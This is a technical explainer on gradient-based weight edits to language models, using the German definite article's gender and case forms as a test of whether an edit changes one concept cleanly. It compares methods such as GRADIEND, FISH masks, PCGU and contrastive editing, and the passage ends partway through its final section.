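# Changing One Concept in a Language Model with Gradient-Based Sparse Weight Edits: Grammatical Gender as the Test Case

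## Grammatical gender and weight edits: the background

A weight edit is a lasting change to the numbers stored inside a language model, intended to alter one thing about the model's predictions and leave the rest as they were. Grammatical gender is a convenient test case. German has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun's gender and its role in the sentence. An experimenter can shift a model from one article towards another, then use its probabilities to see which predictions changed.

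Much of this research comes from Jonathan Drechsel and Steffen Herbold at the University of Passau. Their method, GRADIEND, compresses gradients (measures of how each number in the model affects its errors) into a single value and decodes that value into an update to those numbers. It is easy to confuse how many of the model's numbers an update changes with how many of its predictions change.

### Weights, predictions and gradients

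A language model turns text into probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The models in the German experiments have between 109 million and 3.2 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model receives, until somebody changes them.

Language models commonly learn by predicting either the next word or a masked word. In next-word prediction, which is how *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines language modelling, the model uses only the preceding words. In masked-word prediction, the model fills a gap anywhere in the sentence using the text on both sides. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, give the example "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", where the name indicates "she". Masked-word prediction suits German articles better because an article's form depends on the noun that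 follows, which a left-to-right model has not yet processed when it predicts the article.

In the German sentence "___ Baum ist groß" ("the tree is tall"), the noun *Baum* is masculine and the subject, so the right word is "der". The loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits a chosen target word. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability. If a model gives "der" a probability of 0.90 and "die", the feminine form, 0.05, the loss is 0.11 with "der" as the target and 3.0 with "die".

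For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. Suppose that for one weight the gradient is +0.2 when the target is "der" and −3 when the target is "die". Raising the weight by 0.01 then raises the loss for "der" by about 0.002 and lowers the loss for "die" by about 0.03. The probability of "der" falls from 0.900 to about 0.898, and that of "die" rises from 0.050 to about 0.0515. A small change to one weight has very little effect, but the same calculation is available for millions of weights at once, and the gradient gives a direction for each. The gradient therefore indicates which weights matter for the choice between the two words, though it is accurate only for small changes and becomes less accurate as they grow.

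Researchers in this area call "der" the factual target here, because it is the correct word in this context, and "die" the alternative target, which they contrast with it.

### The German definite article

German has three genders, masculine, neuter and feminine, and four cases, which mark the role of a noun in its sentence. These are the singular forms of "the":

| Case | Typical role | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
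|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | subject | der | das | die |
| Accusative | direct object | den | das | die |
| Dative | indirect object | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | possessor | des | des | der |

Each combination of gender and case is a gender-case cell. The twelve cells share only six forms, so most forms fill two cells, and "der" fills three. Linguists call this sharing of forms syncretism. As a result, few forms identify the case by themselves. Region Hannover's *Praxishilfe Beugungsformen der bestimmten Artikel*, a teaching aid for children about to start school, notes that an unmistakable accusative ("den") appears only with masculine nouns, and an unmistakable dative ("dem") only with masculine and neuter ones. This holds only in the singular, because the plural articles are the same for all three genders and reuse "die", "den" and "der".

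The German article "der" can mark different combinations of gender and case. In "Der Baum gehört der Stadt" ("the tree belongs to the town"), it is masculine nominative before *Baum* and feminine dative before *Stadt*. In "der Rand der Stadt" ("the edge of the town"), the second "der" is feminine genitive.

This makes the articles a good test. Suppose an editor wants a model to put "die" where it now puts "der" before masculine subjects. An edit that changes only the masculine nominative makes "die" more likely before *Baum* and leaves the feminine dative "der" before *Stadt* unchanged. If the edit instead affects the word "der" in general, "der" becomes less likely relative to "die" before both nouns, including in the feminine dative, where no change was intended.

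Alternatively, the edit might make the model treat masculine nouns as feminine in every grammatical case. The probability of "der" would then fall before masculine subjects and rise before masculine indirect objects, where "der" would replace "dem". An edit that only suppressed "der" could not produce that pattern. There are twelve cells in all, so an experimenter can check every one.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing*, chose the articles for this reason. They tested whether models follow an internal rule about gender and case or rely on memorised links between particular words and contexts, and their results suggest a mixture of both. They also faced the left-to-right problem, so they gave their next-word models an added article classifier that uses the context on both sides of the article.

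### Three things called gender

The word "gender" can mean grammatical gender, the gender of a person in the text, or stereotyped association, and researchers have run experiments on all three in language models.

*Gender*, by Kibort and Corbett, adopts an older definition of genders as classes of nouns "reflected in the behavior of associated words", such as articles. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) likewise describes grammatical gender as "nothing more than a classification of nouns" by agreement. In German, the word for "tree" is masculine and the word for "town" is feminine, although neither thing has a sex. The classes are not wholly arbitrary, however. Nouns ending in *-ung* are nearly always feminine and those in *-chen* neuter, and the gender of about 80% of German nouns can be worked out from their form and meaning. A model therefore has both regularities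 to learn and many individual nouns to memorise.

A noun's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it names or describes. In German, *Mädchen* ("girl") is neuter, and *Person* is feminine whatever the person's gender. The two often match, as in "der Arzt" for a male doctor and "die Ärztin" for a female doctor. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* also distinguishes the gender of someone the text refers to from gender that is part of a word's meaning. "Every son loves his parents" refers to no particular son, but "son" still calls for "his".

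Stereotyped association is the tendency to attach a gender to a word that does not specify one. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) calls this social gender, "the bias of an unspecified noun towards a certain gender". Occupations are the standard example. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of German pronouns, measures how strongly models favour one pronoun for an occupation, even when the article and noun signal the other gender. The occupations most strongly associated with "ihn" ("him") and with "sie" ("her") appear to follow stereotypes. The study finds less bias in German pronoun choice than in English, and attributes this to German's extra gender marking, since the article and noun repeat the cue.

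These distinctions limit what an experiment can show. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, argues that gender bias makes sense only for animate beings, because the gender of an inanimate noun is purely a matter of word form. An edit that changes the article before *Baum* therefore provides evidence about grammar but no direct evidence about prejudice. The English experiments with "he" and "she" are about people, so their results may not carry over to German nouns.

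Grammatical gender and the gender of people may be less separate inside a model. In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared many learned features in one multilingual model and found that the English contrast between "he" and "she" was sometimes associated with the German contrast between masculine and feminine. They ran no control comparisons to show how much association to expect by chance, and they offer the finding as a hypothesis. The finding is still a reason to check whether an edit to German articles also changes predictions about people.

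### Lasting edits, steering and fine-tuning

Editing weights is one of several ways to change what a model predicts. Another works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes afresh for each piece of text. Activation steering adds a chosen set of numbers to them while the model runs. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, write the two operations in parallel form:

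- steering: activations ← activations + α × direction
- weight edit: weights ← weights + α × direction

The step size α sets the strength of both steering and weight edits. Steering needs a hook, a piece of code that intervenes on every run, and the original behaviour returns as soon as the operator removes it. A weight edit lasts because the edited weights are saved in a file that anyone can load and run like any other model. Most available tools use steering. Of the eight software packages that Drechsel and Herbold compare in their package paper, six intervene in activations at run time and two rewrite weights.

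Weight edits last, but their effects are not necessarily stronger than those of steering. Drechsel and Herbold compared the two methods on 15 tasks and ten models of up to 9 billion weights. They found the largest effects when they averaged gradients over many contrasting examples and added the average to the weights. But building the steering direction from gradients instead of ordinary activation values roughly doubled the effect of steering. This captured much of the advantage of weight edits without changing any weights, although it depended on choosing a suitable layer of the model. The case for editing weights therefore rests largely on convenience and permanence.

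Fine-tuning also changes weights permanently. It continues the model's training: the software computes a gradient from new examples, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats, often thousands of times. Usually all the weights can change, and the examples determine how. To reduce gender bias, for instance, developers can swap "he" and "she" throughout a body of text and train the model further on the result. A GRADIEND edit also requires training, but of a small separate network. The language model changes only once, when a single direction multiplied by a single number is added to its weights, and subtracting the same quantity restores it.

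The two overlap. Some methods fine-tune a model and use the difference between the new and old weights as a reusable direction. Drechsel and Herbold count these methods among the lasting edits, but note that, unlike GRADIEND, they derive the direction indirectly, from the outcome of training.

### What counts as success

An edit must shift its target, which means moving the probability of the intended word in the intended direction on text where the edit should work. It must also have good containment, the degree to which it changes only the targeted predictions. Any unintended change is called spillover.

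Neither test is very informative alone, because an update of zero is perfectly contained, and an update large enough to wreck the model may still raise the probability of "die" while also making nonsensical output more likely. To avoid damaging the model, experimenters use a language modelling score (LMS), which measures general prediction quality on text that does not involve the concept. They discard any step size that lowers this score by more than a small fraction, commonly 1%.

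However, a good LMS does not show that an edit affected only its target. Drechsel and colleagues compute the score on German news sentences that contain no articles, other determiners or third-person pronouns. It is therefore a fair check on general damage, but it would barely change if a model started writing "die" for "der" throughout the feminine dative. Detecting that kind of spillover requires measuring the neighbouring cells directly.

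### Sparse edits and dense updates

A sparse edit permanently changes a small, chosen share of a model's weights and leaves the rest alone. A dense update changes all or nearly all of the weights considered. GRADIEND's original update is dense. In their 2025 paper, Drechsel and Herbold applied it to the word embeddings and all other weights except those in the final prediction layers. Drechsel and colleagues also call the update in their German study dense. The main findings on English gender bias and German articles therefore come from dense updates.

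Sparsity, the number of weights an edit changes, is also different from containment, which concerns the edit's effect on predictions. A handful of weights can affect thousands of predictions, and an update spread thinly over the whole model can in principle change just one. Experiments are needed to determine whether sparse edits are better contained in practice.

One way to make an edit sparse is to rank the weights by some measure of importance, such as the size of the change GRADIEND proposes for each, and change only those at the top. In the German study, the researchers used the 1,000 most affected weights, about one in 109,000 for the smallest model, to compare edits with one another, but the edits themselves remained dense.

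Pruning takes that further step by shrinking GRADIEND's own network so that it covers fewer of the language model's weights. The language model itself keeps all of its weights, although "pruning" usually means deleting them. GRADIEND's *Pruning guide* describes two kinds. Pre-pruning computes gradients on a small sample of the data before training and keeps, for example, the 1% of weights with the largest gradients. Post-pruning follows training and keeps, for example, the top 5% according to what the network has learned. According to the guide, post-pruning is more accurate because it uses final values rather than estimates. The two can be combined, and one example in the package paper keeps 10% of the weights before training and 1% of the remainder afterwards, which leaves a thousandth of the original number. Drechsel and Herbold added pruning mainly to save memory, running time and storage.

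The remaining method is to choose a small set of weights, freeze the rest and fine-tune the model as usual. The edit is sparse because frozen weights don't change. The new values come from repeated training steps on the model, whereas a pruned GRADIEND edit takes them from one decoded direction.

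## Building the contrast and taking its gradient

### Hiding a word and choosing two targets

Computing a gradient for a grammatical concept requires sentences in which one word depends on that concept. Drechsel and Herbold hide that word and score the model's prediction against two targets. In "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the factual target is "she" and the alternative is "he". The two calculations use the same sentence and differ only in the target.

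In "___ Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur" ("the algorithm analyses the structure"), shortened from an example by Drechsel and colleagues, the blank replaces a masculine nominative article, so the factual target is "der". The alternative target is "die" if the experimenter wants to contrast this cell with the feminine nominative, or "dem" if the contrast is with the masculine dative. The same sentence can also provide an example of the feminine accusative if the experimenter hides "die" instead.

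Every contrast runs in both directions. Masculine nominative sentences have "der" as the factual target and "die" as the alternative, and feminine nominative sentences have the reverse. The two gender-case cells in a contrast differ in gender or case, but not both. Drechsel and colleagues focused on 19 such contrasts. None involves "den", because it fills only one cell, so no other pair of cells swaps the same two words for comparison.

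### What the gradient difference measures

A language model first gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Since the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, the two losses for the German sentence, with z for a logit, are:

- factual loss = −z(der) + log(sum of all exponentiated logits)
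- alternative loss = −z(die) + log(sum of all exponentiated logits)

The sum is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one loss is subtracted from the other:

- factual loss − alternative loss = z(die) − z(der)

The gradient difference, the factual gradient minus the alternative gradient, is therefore the gradient of the gap between two logits. Adding a small multiple of it to the weights widens that gap and makes "die" more likely relative to "der". The weight in the earlier example had a gradient of +0.2 for "der" and −3 for "die", so its gradient difference is 3.2. Raising that weight by 0.01 widens the gap by about 0.032, which increases the ratio of P(die) to P(der) by about 3%.

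The cancellation is easiest to see in the gradient for each word's logit. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives this gradient as the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the target. Suppose the model gives "der" a probability of 0.95, "die" 0.03 and all other words together 0.02.

| | der | die | all other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient with "der" as target | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
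| Gradient with "die" as target | 0.95 | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| Gradient difference | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities appear in both gradients and cancel, leaving only the 1s that mark the targets. The last row would be the same whether the model gave "der" a probability of 0.5 or 0.999.

These gradients are for logits, but an edit needs gradients for weights, which the software calculates by working backwards through the model. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the first step for a model whose last layer is a single matrix with one row of numbers per word. The software multiplies each word's row by the gradient for its logit and adds up the results. With gradients of −1 for "der" and 1 for "die", the total is the row for "die" minus the row for "der". The backward calculation therefore starts from the same numbers in every sentence that contrasts these two words, whatever probabilities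 the model assigns them.

Confidence cancels at the output, but the gradient difference for the weights still varies from one sentence to another. This is because the gradient for a layer's weights combines the error signal from later layers with the layer's input, and both vary with the text.

Likewise, the zero for all other words shows only that the gap between "der" and "die" does not depend directly on the logits of those words, such as "das". But all the logits depend on largely the same weights, so an edit that raises the logit of "die" may also change that of "das".

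### Why confident predictions give weak gradients

With "der" as the target, the gradients in the table are small because the model is already nearly right. If we treat the other words as one, the factual gradient has a length of about 0.06 and the alternative gradient about 1.36, roughly 22 times as long. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this effect for the standard loss, where the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct word approaches 1.

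GRADIEND takes either the factual or the alternative gradient as input and learns to reconstruct the gradient difference from it. In the English experiments, Drechsel and Herbold used the factual gradient. In German, models often give the correct article such a high probability that the factual gradient is almost zero, which made training unstable. Drechsel and colleagues therefore used the alternative gradient, which is much larger because the model gives the wrong article a low probability. Both studies used the gradient difference as the target.

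The GRADIEND package has since adopted the arrangement used for German. aieng-lab's *Tutorial* for the package lists the alternative gradient as the default input and the gradient difference as the default output.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* covers another remedy, a loss that compares the correct word with all other words together. In the worked example, its gradient for the logits would be −1 for "der", 0.6 for "die" and 0.4 for the rest. This gradient stays large when the model is confident, but it spreads the contrast over the whole vocabulary, while the gradient difference confines it to the two chosen words. The paper also cautions that a large gradient for the logits does not guarantee a large one for the weights, which is equally true of the gradient difference.

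### Identity pairs

A contrast between the masculine and feminine nominative uses two of the twelve gender-case cells. Drechsel and colleagues also trained on sentences from the other ten, using the correct article as both the factual and the alternative target. In a feminine dative sentence, for example, both targets are "der", so the two losses are identical and the gradient difference is exactly zero.

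These identity pairs train GRADIEND to produce no update when it receives a gradient from another cell. Every cell gets equal exposure during training, so about five in six batches contain identity pairs. Identity pairs are off by default in the software, and the English experiments trained only on the two contrasted classes.

Identity pairs train GRADIEND not to change other cells, but they constrain only GRADIEND's output, not the edited language model. Training never applies an update to check whether feminine dative predictions have changed. The final edit adds a single direction to weights that all twelve cells use, and Drechsel and colleagues did find changes in cells that the identity pairs covered.

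The confidence problem also affects identity pairs, where both targets are the correct article. Their alternative gradient is the same as the factual gradient, which is close to zero if the model is sure of its answer. GRADIEND can easily learn to produce a near-zero output from a near-zero input, even if it has learned little about grammar, so it may learn less from identity pairs than we would expect from how many there are.

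The results fit this reading. For the German masked-word models, GRADIEND's single number was close to zero on identity pairs. For the multilingual model EuroBERT, it moved away from zero when the sentence contained one of the two contrasted articles. Drechsel and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT distinguishes the German articles less sharply, so its factual gradients still contain usable information.

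### The German sentences and their labels

Searching for specific words is enough to collect some contrasts. In their package paper, Drechsel and Herbold gather sentences with "they" and sentences with "he", "she" or "it" this way. Word searches don't work for German articles because "der" alone fills three cells, so Drechsel and colleagues used spaCy, a software library that labels each word's part of speech, gender, case and number. aieng-lab's *Core classes and use cases* shows the filter for one cell, which selects "der" when it is labelled as a nominative masculine determiner.

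The sentences come from a 2022 copy of German Wikipedia. The researchers kept a sentence only if every occurrence of the chosen article form belonged to the chosen cell. "Der Baum gehört der Stadt" would fail, since its two uses of "der" belong to different cells. They also required:

- a length of 50 to 500 characters
- no more than four occurrences of the article
- no more than three named entities, such as people or places

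Drechsel and colleagues report 19,000 to 61,000 sentences per cell, but they list only 16,075 for the neuter dative. They used 80% of each cell's sentences for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

To measure the noise, they checked 20 texts from each cell by hand. The labels were right in 199 of the 240 texts (83%, though the figure appears as 82% elsewhere in the paper). A text with several hidden articles counted as right only if all of them were. Accuracy ranged from 100% for the masculine accusative to 70% for the feminine accusative and for the masculine and neuter genitive.

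Some errors involve words that are not singular articles, such as "der" used as a relative pronoun ("who" or "which"). Drechsel and colleagues expect these to add mainly random noise. Errors that put an article in the wrong cell are more serious. Because the filter starts from the word itself, these errors always move a sentence between cells that share the same article, which makes those cells look more alike. The researchers would expect the same similarity if a model had memorised words instead of learning a rule.

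Labelling errors are most common for "des", where seven of the 23 articles that spaCy labelled as masculine genitive were neuter. They are rare for "der", where four of 73 hidden articles were assigned to the wrong cell. The "der" cells provide the clearest tests of whether an edit spreads through a shared word. Drechsel and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for the cells with cleaner labels. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the main pattern, though comparisons between the masculine and neuter genitive are less reliable.

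The researchers compute the language modelling score on a neutral set of 9,570 German news sentences. They excluded sentences that contain articles or pronouns, are very short, or consist mostly of names.

### English pronouns compared with race and religion

The English pronoun data are more tightly controlled than the German data. Drechsel and Herbold wanted the first name to be the only clue to the pronoun. They began with 133,910 names and kept 1,398 that are common, belong to one gender and have no other meaning. This removed "Skyler", which both men and women use, and "April", which is also a month.

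They then searched a collection of novels for sentences with exactly one name, followed by the matching "he" or "she". They rejected any sentence that contained the opposite pronoun, a word such as "his" or "herself", or a gendered noun such as "actress". Novels suited this better than Wikipedia, where a model may predict the pronoun from facts it has learned about the person rather than from the name.

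The search produced 83,772 sentences. As a final check, the researchers inserted 50 female and 50 male names into each one and used BERT, a masked-word model, to predict the pronoun. They kept the 27,031 sentences, about a third, for which BERT ranked the correct pronoun first every time. This removes ambiguous sentences, but it also favours sentences whose pronouns are easy for a model to predict, which tend to have small factual gradients.

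For race and religion, Drechsel and Herbold used a much looser procedure. They took Wikipedia sentences containing a word from a fixed list and paired that word with its counterpart for another group, such as "church" with "synagogue" or "mosque". The sets range from 4,043 sentences for Muslim terms to 20,152 for White terms. The researchers did not check what the words meant in context, so "Christian" might be a first name and "black" a colour.

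The rest of the sentence can also reveal the answer. One example in the paper is "Cathedrals of the Roman Catholic ___ in Switzerland". Replacing "Church" with "Mosque" changes the religion but also produces a phrase hardly anyone would write. The gradient difference then reflects both the religious contrast and the oddness of the phrase. In the "Alice" example, replacing "she" with "he" leaves an ordinary sentence that merely conflicts with the name.

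GRADIEND still learned to separate the race and religion classes, but the resulting edits worked less well than those for gender. Drechsel and Herbold attribute this partly to the looser data and recommend strong controls for anyone who intends to rewrite a model. How much the looser data contributed is unknown, because they did not repeat the experiment with cleaner race and religion data and other methods also performed poorly on these two concepts.

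In the German study, Drechsel and colleagues cite the race and religion results as evidence that GRADIEND tolerates noise. Those results support the claim for detecting a concept but not for editing one, which the earlier paper warned is sensitive to noise.

### Targets of several tokens

Language models divide text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. The derivation above assumes that each target is a single token. This is normally true of "he", "she" and the German articles, but a longer word such as "synagogue" may be split into several.

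For masked-word models, Drechsel and Herbold describe inserting one gap per target token and combining the losses. If both targets have the same number of tokens, the cancellation still works at each gap. If the numbers differ, the model receives two different inputs, so the sums of exponentiated logits no longer match. Part of the gradient difference then comes from the number of gaps rather than the concept.

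Left-to-right models pose a further difficulty because their prediction of a second token depends on the first. Drechsel and Herbold's method uses only the next token, so it works when the target is one token or its first token carries most of the meaning.

They suspect that split words weakened their results for the two LLaMA models, the largest they tested. For race and religion, the correlation between GRADIEND's single number and the correct class was 0.71 to 0.90 in these models, compared with at least 0.95 in the smaller ones. This explanation is not entirely consistent with their statement that they removed all targets of more than one token before training. In that case, splitting would have hurt the results by leaving fewer usable examples, not by distorting the gradients.

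### Left-to-right models and the missing noun

A left-to-right model can predict the pronoun in "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could" because the name comes before the gap. Drechsel and Herbold gave such models only the text before the gap. In "___ Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur", the gap comes first, so the model would have no text to base its prediction on.

The article classifier that Drechsel and colleagues added is a prediction head, a small network attached to the end of the model. It works as follows:

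1. A special marker takes the place of the article, and the model reads on past it.
2. The software takes the model's final internal values at the next few tokens and averages them.
3. The classifier uses the average to choose among the six articles.

With too few tokens, the classifier may miss a noun that follows an adjective, and with too many, the noun's contribution is diluted. The researchers used three tokens for GermanGPT-2 and five for LLaMA. They froze the language model while training the head, because otherwise GRADIEND might have learned where this training changed the model instead of how the original model handles articles.

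The head is not very accurate. Its macro F1, which balances missed answers against false ones and averages over the six articles, was between about 0.30 and 0.45. A perfect score is 1, and uniform random guessing would give at most about 0.17. Drechsel and colleagues judged the head good enough to train GRADIEND, but the results were less clear than for masked-word models. For example, identity pairs no longer stayed close to zero. A weak classifier would produce this pattern because it is rarely confident, so its factual gradients are not small. aieng-lab's *Decoder-only models*, the documentation for this feature, also warns of less sharp results.

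These gradients pass through the added head before they reach the language model, so they show which weights help the head identify an article from the words after it. When the model writes German, it instead generates the article first and then the noun, and different weights may matter for that.

According to aieng-lab, the current software uses the model's own next-word predictions to measure how an edit changes the probabilities, even if the added head was used in training. Drechsel and colleagues, however, write that they evaluated their left-to-right models with the head. The two procedures may give different results, which adds to the uncertainty. The masked-word models give more direct evidence about German articles because they need no added head.

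## Choosing which weights to change

The gradient difference gives one number for each weight in the model. A sparse edit changes only some of the weights, so the experimenter needs a rule that scores and ranks them and freezes those below a cut-off. The original GRADIEND has no such rule. Drechsel and Herbold gave its network three trainable parameters for each language model weight it covers, plus one more, so it needs about 300 million parameters to cover 100 million weights.

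A selection rule must also specify whether to rank weights individually or in groups, where each group is accepted or rejected whole. The groups are usually the rows or columns of a weight matrix, which a layer multiplies by a list of input numbers to produce a list of output numbers. A group contains either all the weights that multiply one input number or all the weights that produce one output number. Which of these is a row and which is a column depends on the paper's convention.

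### Ranking by the size of the gradient

The simplest rule measures how large each weight's gradient is over a set of examples. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, applied it to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeated itself until it ran out of room. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run 64 batches of text, each about 4,096 tokens long, through the frozen model and compute the gradient for every weight in 150 of its matrices.
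2. For each weight, add up the absolute values of its gradients.
3. Rank the weights across the whole model and keep the k largest totals.
4. Train only those k weights.

Syed set k, the number of individual weights selected, between 140 and 139,750 in a model with 873 million weights. Selecting them requires only one forward and one backward pass per batch and one running total per weight.

Taking absolute values before summing stops gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. A weight whose gradient is +2 on one batch and −2 on the next gets a total of 4, although no single change to it would help on both. Selecting such a weight does little harm in Syed's procedure, because later training determines how each chosen weight moves. It matters more for an edit like GRADIEND's, which adds one fixed direction to the weights.

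Syed's rule is a variant of the FISH mask, a method from *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* by Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021). The FISH mask averages squared gradients instead of adding up absolute ones. The justification starts from the model's predictions. If δ is a small change to the weights, the average distance between the old and new predictions is roughly proportional to δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a model of 330 million weights means about 10¹⁷ entries. Sung and colleagues keep only the entries that pair each weight with itself:

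- score of a weight = average over the examples of (gradient of the log-probability)²

Under this simplification, changing one weight by δ changes the predictions by an amount proportional to δ² times the weight's score, so a weight with a high score strongly affects the output. The score ignores interactions between weights.

Strictly, the average should also include every word the model might predict, in proportion to its probability. Using only the correct word is faster, and Sung and colleagues found almost no difference in the results.

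Squaring the gradients makes large ones count for more. If one weight has gradients of 3, 0 and 0 on three examples, its sum is 3 and its sum of squares is 9. If another has a gradient of 1.5 on all three, its sum is 4.5 and its sum of squares is 6.75. Syed's rule would rank the second weight higher, while the FISH mask would rank the first higher.

Sung and colleagues tested the FISH mask on BERT-large using GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Training 0.5% of the weights gave an average score of 82.6, against 82.5 for training all of them. Thirty-two examples were enough to choose the weights. The mask worked less well for an image classifier trained from scratch. Accuracy was 78.5% when they trained the same 0.5% of weights throughout, 90.5% when they chose the weights again on each pass through the data, and 93.9% with ordinary training. The weights that matter evidently change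 as a network learns, so a single ranking is more reliable for a trained model that an edit changes only slightly.

These results are about learning a task, where any useful change to the predictions is acceptable. An edit to one German article has to leave most predictions unchanged, and a weight can have a high score whether it affects one prediction or thousands.

The size of a weight's gradient also depends partly on the layer's input, not just on the concept, so a weight whose input is always large tends to accumulate a large total. Of the 1,398 weights in Syed's edit, 888 multiplied just four inputs, all in the first three layers. These inputs varied least from one position in the text to the next. Changing the weights on a nearly constant input adds nearly the same amount at every position. Syed confirmed this for an edit restricted to those four inputs by adding three fixed vectors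 to the unedited model's activations, which gave the same accuracy as the edit.

A constant push suited Syed's purpose, which was to make the model finish its reasoning whatever the problem. A constant push towards "die" would be a poor outcome for German articles, because it would also act before masculine and neuter nouns, and in every grammatical case. The same concentration may not appear in BERT, because BERT has bias terms, the constants that many networks add in each layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B has none, so a constant input is its easiest way to produce a constant output.

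### Comparing the directions of two gradients

Partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU) disregards the size of the gradient and looks at its direction. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, designed it to reduce gender stereotypes about occupations. It works as follows:

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in one pronoun. The researchers used 240 pairs, such as one about a professor who misses a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing a keynote.
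2. Compute the gradient of each pronoun's probability.
3. Split every weight matrix into vectors, by input or by output, and split the two gradients in the same way.
4. For each vector, compute the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
5. Change only the k vectors with the lowest similarity, in the direction that makes the stereotypical pronoun less likely.

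Because the two sentences share their grammar and most of their meaning, weights whose gradients agree probably handle those shared aspects, and weights whose gradients diverge probably handle gender. Yu and colleagues ignored the length of the gradients because they considered it too dependent on unrelated values.

The unit has to be a vector because a single weight's gradient is one number, and the cosine similarity between two numbers can only be 1 or −1, which gives no ranking. In a version of BERT with 110 million weights, splitting by input gives about 114,000 vectors and splitting by output about 88,000. The best value of k varied widely. For vectors split by input, it was 3,000 (about 3% of the total) in one version of BERT and 14,000 (about 12%) in another.

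PCGU ranks the vectors again for every batch, but this adds only a cosine calculation to an ordinary training step. On one graphics processor, a batch of 64 pairs took about four seconds with vectors split by input and 50 seconds with vectors split by output. Yu and colleagues attribute the slower time to slow code.

To support changing only a subset of the weights, the researchers compared it with updating every weight. They measured how often the model preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one. For one version of BERT, this score fell from 0.873 to 0.837 when they changed 3,000 vectors and to 0.596 when they updated every weight. The comparison supports changing fewer weights, but it is weaker evidence for using cosine similarity to choose them, because updating every weight is also a larger change.

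Ignoring length can also lead PCGU to choose vectors that have little effect. Suppose that the two gradients are (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) for one vector, and (10, 0) and (8, 6) for another. The similarities are −1 and 0.8, so PCGU would choose the first vector, even though a small change to it would hardly affect either pronoun. The gradient difference for the second vector is (2, −6), which is more than 3,000 times as long as the difference for the first.

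The ranking also depends on small differences when the two words together have nearly all of the probability. Any change that raises one word's probability must then lower the other's, so the two gradients are nearly opposite in every vector. This could easily happen with German articles, because few other words fit the gap.

Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, applied PCGU to left-to-right models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. Their bias score did not change when they updated fewer than 20% of the vectors, which is already too many for a sparse edit. In LLaMA-2 7B, updating the top 20% reduced bias slightly, and updating the top 25% reduced it much more. They concluded that the ranking ignores how easily each vector can change the bias. This is to be expected, because the ranking ignores gradient length.

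The 20% threshold may not be a fixed property of the method, because the researchers tuned the step size with 30% of the vectors and kept it for other shares, so the smaller edits were also weaker. Their contrast was also less direct than the original. Words such as "woman" can occupy several tokens, so they asked the models to choose between options labelled A and B and compared the gradients for those two letters. Computing time was another obstacle, since one pass through the training data took about six hours on two large graphics processors for each of the two biggest models.

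### Pruning GRADIEND

GRADIEND prunes by ranking individual weights and keeping the highest-ranked ones. It ranks them by the absolute value of their averaged gradients before training, or of GRADIEND's learned numbers afterwards.

Drechsel and Herbold tested pruning on the contrast between the masculine and feminine nominative, "der" and "die". Keeping 10% of the weights before training achieved most of the available memory savings, about a factor of three. The saving is smaller than tenfold because the software still has to load the whole language model and compute its gradients. Training time fell by less than memory use. Pruning after training saves resources only in later steps, such as analysing or storing the result.

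After pruning, GRADIEND still separated the two classes and its edits still shifted the article probabilities, except when the researchers kept very few weights. Many moderately pruned versions shifted the probabilities at least as far as the unpruned one. The shifts rose and fell unevenly as pruning increased, because the software tests only a limited list of step sizes and picks one for each edit.

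The researchers also checked whether early pruning discards the weights that GRADIEND would otherwise change most. They took the 1,000 weights that the unpruned version affected most and measured recall, the proportion that survived pruning. Recall was close to 100% when they kept 10% of all weights, and at least 90% in most settings when they kept 1%. Keeping 1% at random would preserve about ten of the 1,000. Averaging the gradients of a few sentences therefore predicts quite well which weights GRADIEND will change most. Using more than eight sentences added little unless the researchers kept less than 1% of the weights.

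Based on these results, the package provisionally defaults to keeping 10% of the weights, sampling eight sentences and ranking by the alternative gradient. The alternative gradient performed about as well as the gradient difference and takes half as many backward passes. All of these results come from one contrast and one random seed.

High recall is also a limited goal, because it means that the pruned edit concentrates on mostly the same weights as the dense update, including any that cause the dense update to affect other gender-case cells. The main reason to prune is therefore efficiency. The ablation did not measure whether pruning improved containment.

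### Comparing two models with opposite stereotypes

Local contrastive editing finds weights by comparing finished models, without ranking gradients at all. Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, built the comparison in four steps:

1. Collect Wikipedia sentences that contain one gendered word, such as "aunt", and one stereotyped word, such as "childcare".
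2. Make two versions of the collection by swapping gendered words, so that every sentence fits the stereotype in one version and contradicts it in the other.
3. Fine-tune a copy of BERT on each version.
4. Shrink both models by removing the 10% of weights closest to zero, resetting the others to their initial values and fine-tuning again. Repeat until the model has lost the desired share of its weights, up to 40%.

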